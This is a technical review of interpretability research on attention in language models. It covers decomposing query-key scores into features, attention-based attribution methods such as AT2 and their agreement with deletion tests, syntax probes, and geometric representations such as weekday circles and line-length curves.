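Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also needed to know which heads to decompose. For a feature $f_s$ at position $j$ that influences a feature $f_t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, they calculated how much of the influence each head carries,

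$$z_s z_t\, a_{ij}\,\bigl(f_s W_V W_O \cdot f_t\bigr),$$

which they call the head's loading. The calculation is practical only between neighbouring layers, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, dictionaries of the kind described above, on the residual stream at every layer. In exchange, influence that passes through feed-forward networks is no longer linear, so it may hold only for the prompt at hand.

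On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose a set of heads with high loadings, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and weakened the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally" only where those heads computed their scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they prevented other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that the others had been compensating. An earlier set of heads had carried "Aunt" over to "Sally". Their scores came mostly from first-name features in the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key, so they didn't rely on position alone.

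In the multiple-choice question, the heads that picked the answer responded to features for "correct answer" in the key. Part of the attention score came from the constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when the text doesn't require one. Moving the "correct answer" features to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23", the query contained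 a feature for numbers that go up in fives, which matched the 5, so the model could confirm the sum without first adding 18 and 5.

For the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est*, the model answered "grand" with the help of attention heads whose queries contained features for "opposite". Inhibiting those features made the model offer synonyms of "small" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a similar prompt in a model with sparse attention and found that five query-key pairs carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". It describes its results as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues', but the agreement is loose, because the "opposite" features in the sparse model acted mainly on the keys rather than the queries.

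These interventions are better evidence than a list of large terms, since they changed the queries or keys and left the value-output part unchanged. But they cover only a handful of prompts, which the researchers chose. The method also explains scores, while an attention weight depends on how a position's score compares with all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including those that reduce attention, but someone has to look through them by hand to find which ones determined which positions got the most attention. The researchers also set aside the effect of word order, which matters if a text mentions two aunts.

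### Learning features for attention itself

Three months earlier, Jermyn and colleagues had tried to learn features designed for attention with a multitoken transcoder. Its encoder computes how active each feature is at the source position. The feature's combination of heads then moves that activity to the destination, where a decoder writes the result.

One such feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment and changed sign when the text negated it. These features can show what information moves and from where, but they use the original heads' attention patterns, so they don't explain why the heads formed those patterns.

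Jermyn and colleagues tried giving each head matched pairs of query and key features. Each query feature could interact only with its partner, so 1,000 features on each side would allow 1,000 interactions instead of a million. The learned pairs were often readable. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables within words that begin with C or K. But a small number of active pairs couldn't reproduce the heads' real attention patterns accurately. However many features the researchers allowed, all but about 1,000 induction features contributed little, because the rest were inactive or cancelled out. The researchers suspected that features which match along a single dimension are too simple to reproduce the patterns.

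### HeadVis and behaviour on broad data

Explaining one attention weight gives little information about what the head does on other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying a head over a broad range of data. A user picks a head from a chart of summary measures, reads the passages on which it is most active, and splits any query-key link into pairs of features. Another view plots the head's queries, keys and outputs to show whether they form separate clusters. In Anthropic's own version, users can also type test sentences. The researchers studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

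One head did induction on rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for line breaks after that sound. Its value-output part then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so only its query-key part was new.

Earlier research had described another head as measuring the width of a line of text. On broad data, the head also linked the pieces of long words and the two pieces of years that the tokenizer splits, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs fell into clusters that matched these three behaviours. The feature pairs for years suggested that the head should link the pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention maps nor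 the feature pairs had revealed.

The head that selected answers in multiple-choice questions was harder to describe. None of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seemed to find and copy content the model had marked as relevant, whether in a classification task or a dialogue. Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general function, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

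The last head attended between names of places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query and key matrices produced this pattern by turning the vectors for a country and its own cities away from each other. Their average cosine similarity, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same one, was 0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the matrices were applied. For cities elsewhere, the average after the matrices was close to zero.

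In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. This makes no sense from the attention map alone, but the feature pairs showed that "a" carried a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head gives little weight to matching places, but they don't explain why the weight was so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries.

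Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The warning applies to their own 98% figure, since many of the passages that activated this head didn't fit the odd-one-out pattern, and equally to heads that other researchers have named after a single task.

### The cost of features

Splitting scores into features produces many terms. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features at each position. With a hundred features at each of the two positions being compared, a single score has 10,000 pairs, and each head has a score for every pair of positions. Sorting the pairs by size helps if a few are much larger than the rest. But when Kamath and colleagues changed the prompt to "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" and a match on names of aunts and uncles contributed separately, along with several other kinds of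 interaction. They called their two-part account a dramatic oversimplification.

The features are incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with features in place of its feed-forward networks, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. For an individual prompt, they restore the exact output by adding the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but have no explanation. Because these errors hid the inputs from other tokens, Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model decided that 1945 was correct. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so one cause may appear in a list of terms as many small ones.

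*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without training a dictionary or a probe, which removes one source of error. But the heads themselves may be part of the difficulty. A head's score can depend on matches in as many dimensions as its queries have, and Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads can't be broken down into one-dimensional matches. They also know of no confirmed case of an attention feature spread over several heads in a real language model, although Jermyn and colleagues' results had suggested that such features exist.

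### Decomposing by component

Another approach, which takes less compute, splits the residual stream by which component of the model wrote each piece. It requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error, since the stream is exactly the sum of what the components wrote. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) builds on the observation that a feed-forward network can be read in the same way as attention. Each neuron has a key and a value, and it writes the value in proportion to how strongly the incoming vector activates the key. One backward procedure can therefore pass credit through both the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. In an attention head, it can divide the credit among the components that shaped the query, the key and the value.

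They tested it on the older model GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Alice". When credit passed through keys alone, the right name ranked highest on 21 of 100 prompts. Following queries and values as well raised this to 97. A method that follows only one of a head's inputs can evidently miss most of the explanation.

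A high rank for "Alice" could simply reflect copying, so Chen and colleagues also traced the credit for the wrong answer, "Bob". The first "Bob" received 22% of the positive credit and the second 7%, about what an unrelated name received in the same place. This fits earlier research on this model, which found that it rejects "Bob" because the name is repeated. The final heads attend to "Alice" because other heads respond to the repetition by altering the final heads' queries, and the method recovered this connection every time. In five other models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention again received more credit than the second.

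All of these tests used one task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. To find the known connections, Chen and colleagues had to look separately at queries, keys and values, because an overall ranking favoured components that merely lay on many paths. On an unfamiliar task, nobody would know in advance which of the three to examine. The method also identifies only a component, such as a particular head in layer 8, and not what that head wrote, so the reader still has to find out what it does.

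## Whether attention-based scores predict the effect of removing text

Readers of a model's answer often want to know whether the answer would have been different without a certain passage. Running the model again without the passage answers this, but a long document would require many runs, because it contains many passages and far more combinations of them. The model has already computed its attention weights, so a score based on them would avoid a lot of computation if it predicted the results of those runs.

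### Learning which heads to trust

The best evidence that attention-based scores can predict the effect of removing text comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). They noticed that some heads' weights are more useful than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, used a report of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended to the distances of his three field goals, but two other heads attended to words that seemed unrelated to the answer. Averaging the weights over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

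Their method, AT2, therefore replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\tau(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,A_h(s),$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient that sets how much the head counts. Suppose one head gives passage A 0.6 of its attention and passage B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average favours B, by 0.40 to 0.35. With coefficients of 3 for the first head and 0.2 for the second, A scores 1.82 and B only 0.44.

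The researchers learn the coefficients once for each model:

1. The model answers 2,000 sample prompts.
2. For each prompt, the researchers drop every context token with a probability of one half and record how likely the model is to give its original answer from what is left. They repeat this 32 times.
3. They add up the scores of the remaining tokens, and adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer.

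A token is dropped by blocking all attention to it in every layer, which amounts to deleting it without changing the other tokens' position numbers.

The fitting takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed because the software didn't store them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the scored text included the model's own intermediate reasoning. They measured how much removing the five top-scoring items lowered the probability of an answer, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random removals. On both measures, AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method. Even on Phi-3.5-mini,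 where average attention performed quite poorly, AT2 roughly matched a method that fits a new linear model for each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

Using AT2's scores to choose which passages to keep also improved models' answers to questions that require facts from two passages among many irrelevant ones. The improvement was larger than with the method that needs 32 extra runs per answer.

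Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of many removals, but a plain average can lose that information. The coefficients don't show how the model works, because a head could have a large coefficient merely by attending to the same passages as the heads that move the information.

AT2 also assumes that the effects of separate passages add up. Suppose two passages state the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test gives both a score of zero. If each passage is instead removed at random half the time, the model always has the fact when the first passage stays, and has it half the time when the first passage is removed. A linear fit to these results therefore gives each passage half the credit. It correctly predicts the damage from removing both passages but overestimates the damage from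 removing one.

### Tracing relevance with the weights held constant

Relevance propagation needs no fitting. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from two versions of it with leave-one-out scores in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The two versions are AttnLRP and an earlier method by Ali and colleagues, which holds the attention weights constant.

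The first two columns of numbers give the correlation with leave-one-out. The last column gives the gap between the model's output when words are removed cumulatively from lowest score to highest and its output when they are removed in the opposite order. A larger gap means a better ranking.

| Method | Short reviews: correlation | Long reviews: correlation | Long reviews: gap in cumulative removal |
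|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones. When You et al. held them constant in only some layers, most of the benefit came from the middle and late layers. On short reviews, the best single layers to change were around the 6th and 10th of 12, while in early layers AttnLRP's own rule could be better.

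They blame AttnLRP's linear approximation of softmax. The approximation works for small changes to a score, but removing a word is a large change. When a head spreads its attention evenly, AttnLRP may also spread credit over words that have no effect.

A second problem is that AttnLRP splits a product's score equally between its factors, so the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, in $2\times3\times4=24$, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any one of them to zero would lower the product by 24. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Those networks had no softmax, which fixes the order in an ordinary transformer, so the size of this problem in language models is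 unknown.

The last column of the table shows that leave-one-out was much worse than either relevance method at ranking words for cumulative removal in long reviews. This is probably because long reviews are repetitive, so few single words are indispensable. A method can therefore disagree with leave-one-out and still better predict the effect of removing many words.

These results come from sentiment classifiers, which may depend little on precise matches between words. When a generative model has to find the right name in a text, as in the Aunt Sally prompt, constant weights can leave out the most important part of the explanation.

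A list of separate scores can't show that one word matters only because another is present. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how the presence of one token changes AttnLRP's score for another. In a radiology prompt given to Gemma 3, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". The paper presents its language-model results as qualitative examples and doesn't test whether these interactions predict the effect of removing both words.

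### Influential words and highly attended words

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one earlier word at a time while a generative model reasoned through a question. They called the deleted word a pivot if its deletion changed which word the model ranked first as the next word. Pivots can look trivial. In one answer, deleting an "and" 17 words back lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, ranked first instead.

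In Qwen-3.5-4B, the only model measured, pivots received between 1.7 and 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the dataset. Other words received at most 0.75 times the average. Recency may explain some of the difference, because models tend to attend more to recent words, and deleting a recent word may also be more likely to change the word the model predicts next.

They then used attention to choose which prompt tokens to suppress. They zeroed the stored key and value vectors of the 5% of tokens that had received the most attention, and had the model answer again. For comparison, they did the same with the 5% that had received the least. The table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of questions.

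| Model | Nothing suppressed | Most attended suppressed | Least attended suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5% | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.2% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.9% | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.5% | 67.9% | 77.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that highly attended words are often ones the model depends on. In all four models, suppressing the most attended tokens did more harm than suppressing the least attended ones, which supports attention as a measure of influence. But the harm was small in three of them, and some of it may have come from suppressing attention sinks, which would rank near the top of any list ordered by attention.

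Deleting words identified the ones a model's accuracy depended on far better than attention did. On a set of school mathematics problems, suppressing the most attended 5% of tokens barely changed Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy, from 72.3% to 72.6%. Suppressing only the word whose deletion had most affected the response reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy went from 86.5% to 87.2% when the most attended tokens were suppressed, and to 67.9% when the word chosen by deletion was suppressed.

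An influential word can either help or mislead the model. To tell which, the researchers asked the model whether its response depended on each influential word, then suppressed the most influential word that the model called irrelevant. This raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Their question was somewhat leading because it described common words such as "the" as almost always filler.

### Moving attention without changing the text

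If attention to a word determines its influence, increasing that attention should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya tested this on function words, meaning articles, common prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help models carry context forward. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all layers and heads:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\delta \quad\text{if token } j \text{ is a function word.}$$

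With the largest bonus, 2, attention to function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but the starting values were very small, so the absolute increases were only 0.0018 and 0.0027.

| Model | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
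| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Harm of up to 5.0 points, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 points at 40–90 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it. Their experiment is too weak to establish this. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90. The measured shift is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A final increase of only 16% to 24% would require function words to have already held about 80% of a head's attention. It is also hard to tell how much the models' behaviour changed, because Dangal and Shakya report the effects as points of "degradation", a term they also use for the decline of attention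 with distance.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each trial gave the model four sentences about invented names and checked whether it ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. LLaMA's attention also fell more steeply, by 90% compared with 82% for OPT, so its lower success rate is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite.

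A better argument for their view is that both models retrieved facts more often as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though average attention fell. But the spacing between the facts changed too, so distance may not have been the cause.

An experiment with added commas gives their view some support. Inserting commas between adjacent content words, to approximate clause boundaries, hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words. At 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. However, a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute, while extra attention to an existing comma only copies more of what is already there. The random words were also inserted at random positions, so the placement may matter as much as the comma.

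### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in such reasoning matter. They studied 20 solutions that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B wrote for difficult mathematics problems. Half of the solutions were wrong, and their average length was 144 sentences.

For their main measure, they replaced a sentence instead of deleting it. They had the model continue 100 times from the point just before the sentence and kept the continuations in which the next sentence meant something different. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence. If the answers differed a lot, they counted the sentence as important.

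In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading for 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in expected accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the sentence, a common shortcut, would have missed the rise because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

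To score sentences by attention, Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few much earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads mostly favoured the same sentences, typically ones that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked a result, and gave little attention to ordinary calculations. Resampling also ranked planning and doubt above calculation, so the two methods gave similar rankings for kinds of sentence. For individual sentences, the correlation between attention from receiver heads and the effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Sentence position may account for some of that correlation.

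In a third test, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. These effects correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Although blocking attention is an intervention, it agreed with resampling no better than the receiver heads' attention did. One reason is that blocking attention to a sentence while keeping the rest of the text measures its direct effect on later sentences. Resampling also includes indirect effects, because a different plan leads the model to write different calculations. A low correlation with resampling is therefore not enough to show that attention measures direct use poorly.

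### When the intervention misleads

All these studies judge scores by the effects of interventions, which can be hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda found that when an experimenter removes a head, later heads may compensate. If a head that copies a name from the text has a backup, removing it hardly changes the answer, so its attention map seems irrelevant even though it shows where the name came from in the normal run. Removing the name from the text leaves both heads with nothing to copy, so the answer changes and the same map seems like a good guide. Experimenters can hold the other heads' attention fixed to measure what the first head contributes, but they then learn less about what the model would do without it.

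When experimenters delete a word, a head's weights on the remaining words grow to make up the difference, as they do when a model loses an attention sink. The head may then pick up the same information from a repetition elsewhere, or irrelevant information that it had given almost no weight.

Deletion also creates text unlike anything a person would write. When half the tokens are dropped at random, as in AT2's fitting, the model's answer may become less likely because the prompt no longer makes sense. Replacing text can also cause problems. Dangal and Shakya replaced function words with line breaks, which have a meaning of their own, and their estimates varied by up to a factor of two when they repeated the experiment. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention forces the model to process unfamiliar internal states.

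Jiang and colleagues found influential words by deleting them, which shifts the position of everything that follows. When they zeroed the words' stored vectors instead, their procedure chose the same word on at least 90% of questions in two models, so their results are less likely to depend on the method of removal. Zeroing isn't equivalent to deletion, though, because the vectors for later words in the prompt already contain information from the zeroed word, and its position still receives a share of the attention.

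Resampling avoids unnatural text because the model writes the replacement. But it takes a lot of compute, roughly 14,000 continuations for a solution of average length, and works only for text the model generated. For a user's document, someone has to choose the replacement.

### Which scores to use for which question

A learned combination of attention heads is the best-supported way to find which parts of a document an answer depended on, if fitting it to the model is practical. A plain average over heads may work on one model and fail on another, so it should first be checked against the effects of removing some of the text. If a document repeats information, those checks should remove several passages together.

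Attention is less reliable for finding a single decisive word, and deleting words one at a time works better when the prompt is short enough. For long reasoning, attention from receiver heads can suggest which sentences to resample, but its correlation of about 0.2 is too low for it to replace resampling. None of these scores shows whether the model was right to rely on the text it used.

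## Reading relations from the geometry of representations

An attention weight can show that a head connected two words, but not what relation the model found between them. A weight of 0.4 from "chase" to "cats" looks the same whether the head links verbs to their subjects or links neighbouring words. Some researchers therefore look for relations in the vectors that represent the words.

The best argument for this approach is that later layers can use a relation, such as "cats" being the subject of "chase", only if the residual stream encodes it, regardless of which heads or feed-forward networks computed it. But the vectors also encode many other things, so researchers have to find the part that holds the relation.

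### Distances that match a parse tree

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "cats chase mice", both nouns depend on the verb, so "cats" is one step from "chase" and two steps from "mice". In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether distances between a model's vectors match these steps. They trained a matrix $B$ to pick out the relevant part of each vector, so that

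$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of steps between words } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$ at a chosen layer. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 5) for "cats", (0, 0, −2) for "chase" and (0, 1, 4) for "mice". The last number might indicate whether a word is a noun. If $B$ keeps only the first two numbers, the distances match the tree.

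| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, full vectors | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" and "chase" | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| "chase" and "mice" | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| "cats" and "mice" | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not settle why. One possible reason is that ordinary distances can't exactly represent a verb with three dependents. Each dependent must be one step from the verb and two from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, two dependents can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of the verb, and three points can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the dependents only need to lie at right angles to one another as seen from the verb.

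The researchers recovered a tree by joining all the words of a sentence with the links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched the annotated tree, ignoring direction. Besides BERT, they tested ELMo, an older model based on LSTMs.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no vectors | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
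| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it mixes context into the vectors without having learned anything about language. The gap between 59.8% and 77.0% must therefore come from what ELMo learned. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but giving $B$ more than 64 or 128 output dimensions brought no improvement, so the relevant part of the vectors is small.

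The probe did far better than the best single head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on parse trees and can draw on the combined output of many heads.

### Adding the type of relation

Distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added this information with a polar probe, which uses the direction from one word's vector to another's as well as the distance. For two links with difference vectors $s$ and $s'$, training also minimises

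$$\bigl(\cos(Bs, Bs') - t\bigr)^2,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the links have the same grammatical type and 0 otherwise. Links of the same type should then point the same way, and links of different types should be at right angles. In the three-word example, the step from "chase" to "cats" is (1, 0) and the step from "chase" to "mice" is (0, 1). If subjects always lie along the first axis and objects along the second, the direction shows which animal is doing the chasing.

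The researchers measured how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types. The polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%. The raw vectors reached 80% without any probe, probably because nouns, verbs and other word classes already form clusters. On a language model with random weights, the polar probe scored 50%, which is chance, so the probe couldn't have created the pattern by itself. Recovering whole trees with the right links, directions and types was harder, with scores of 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B.

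Both probes are observational. They show that a person can read grammar from the vectors, but only causal tests of the subspace could show that the model uses this information.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A trained probe's accuracy may also come partly from what the probe has learned itself, rather than from what the language model represents. A probe that labels parts of speech, for example, could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and relabel the whole text accordingly, so "walk" might become an adverb wherever it appears (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). A probe that does well on these random labels is good at memorising. A probe's selectivity is its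 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes at similar accuracy in part-of-speech tagging. This is reassuring for the structural and polar probes, which are linear, although measuring tree distances is a different task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode a property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe labelled parts of speech with about 94.3% accuracy but also scored 74.5% on random labels. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that vectors can't help with random labels. If a vector preserves a word's identity, a probe can use it to look up the word's random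 label, and Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's vectors usually do preserve word identity.

A control also has to test for the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer. States from earlier in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often when copied, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls.

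### Days of the week on a circle

Interventions give better evidence that a model uses a shape, and research on days of the week includes them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that need more than one dimension, including circles of weekdays and of months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. Adding two days means turning about 103°, which leads from Saturday past Sunday to Monday without a special rule for wrapping around the week. Engels and colleagues report causal evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such questions. They also report that the circles represent time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday evening.

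In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the points between the days, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how much the output changed. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. It changed more smoothly when they did the same near the end of the model.

They then looked for something that the points between days on the circle might represent. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the weekday's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday's vector halfway to Thursday's hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance in a direction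 outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

The days are therefore in the right order, but the curve that researchers draw between them has no clear meaning in the model. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can represent a concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation, so the causal results for Mistral and Llama may not hold for every circle.

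### Counting characters along a curve

The weekday circle relates concepts to one another, wherever they appear in a text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a relation between two positions in the same text and found that it depends on both geometry and attention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text.

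The model receives tokens, not characters, and has to infer the width from earlier lines. In one prompt, a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. Adding "tin" and a space would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" and a space would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. It does this in several steps:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its estimate is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens.
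2. The heads' outputs add up to a position on a curve. For counts from 1 to 150, six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors. At each line break, a similar curve records the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. Their query-key matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The heads then attend to the line break when the current line is almost full.
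4. Several boundary heads use different offsets. One of them responds in much the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but their combined output distinguishes the two.
5. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the likely next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the rotation works. Suppose each character is worth 6° around a circle, so a width of 50 lies at 300° and a count of 42 at 252°. A head that turns its queries by 48° aligns the two, with eight characters left. At a count of 20, the turned query points to 168°, which is 132° away from the width, so the dot product is negative. If the count were a single number, the head could only multiply it by the width, and the score would keep rising along the line with no peak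 to mark the boundary.

In the real model, the cosine similarity between count vectors and width vectors in the residual stream was at most about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transformed the vectors, the best-matched pairs had a similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account with interventions. Removing the count subspace strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" prompt with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only the six dimensions.

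They also created a kind of visual illusion. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks sections in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mostly from code, and many of them also drew attention away from the line break.

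An attention map alone would show a boundary head attending to a line break, much as BERT's heads attend to a separator when their usual function doesn't apply. The curves explain why the attention to the line break matters and why it appears near the end of a line. But attention heads build the curves and compare them, so the geometry doesn't replace an account of attention.

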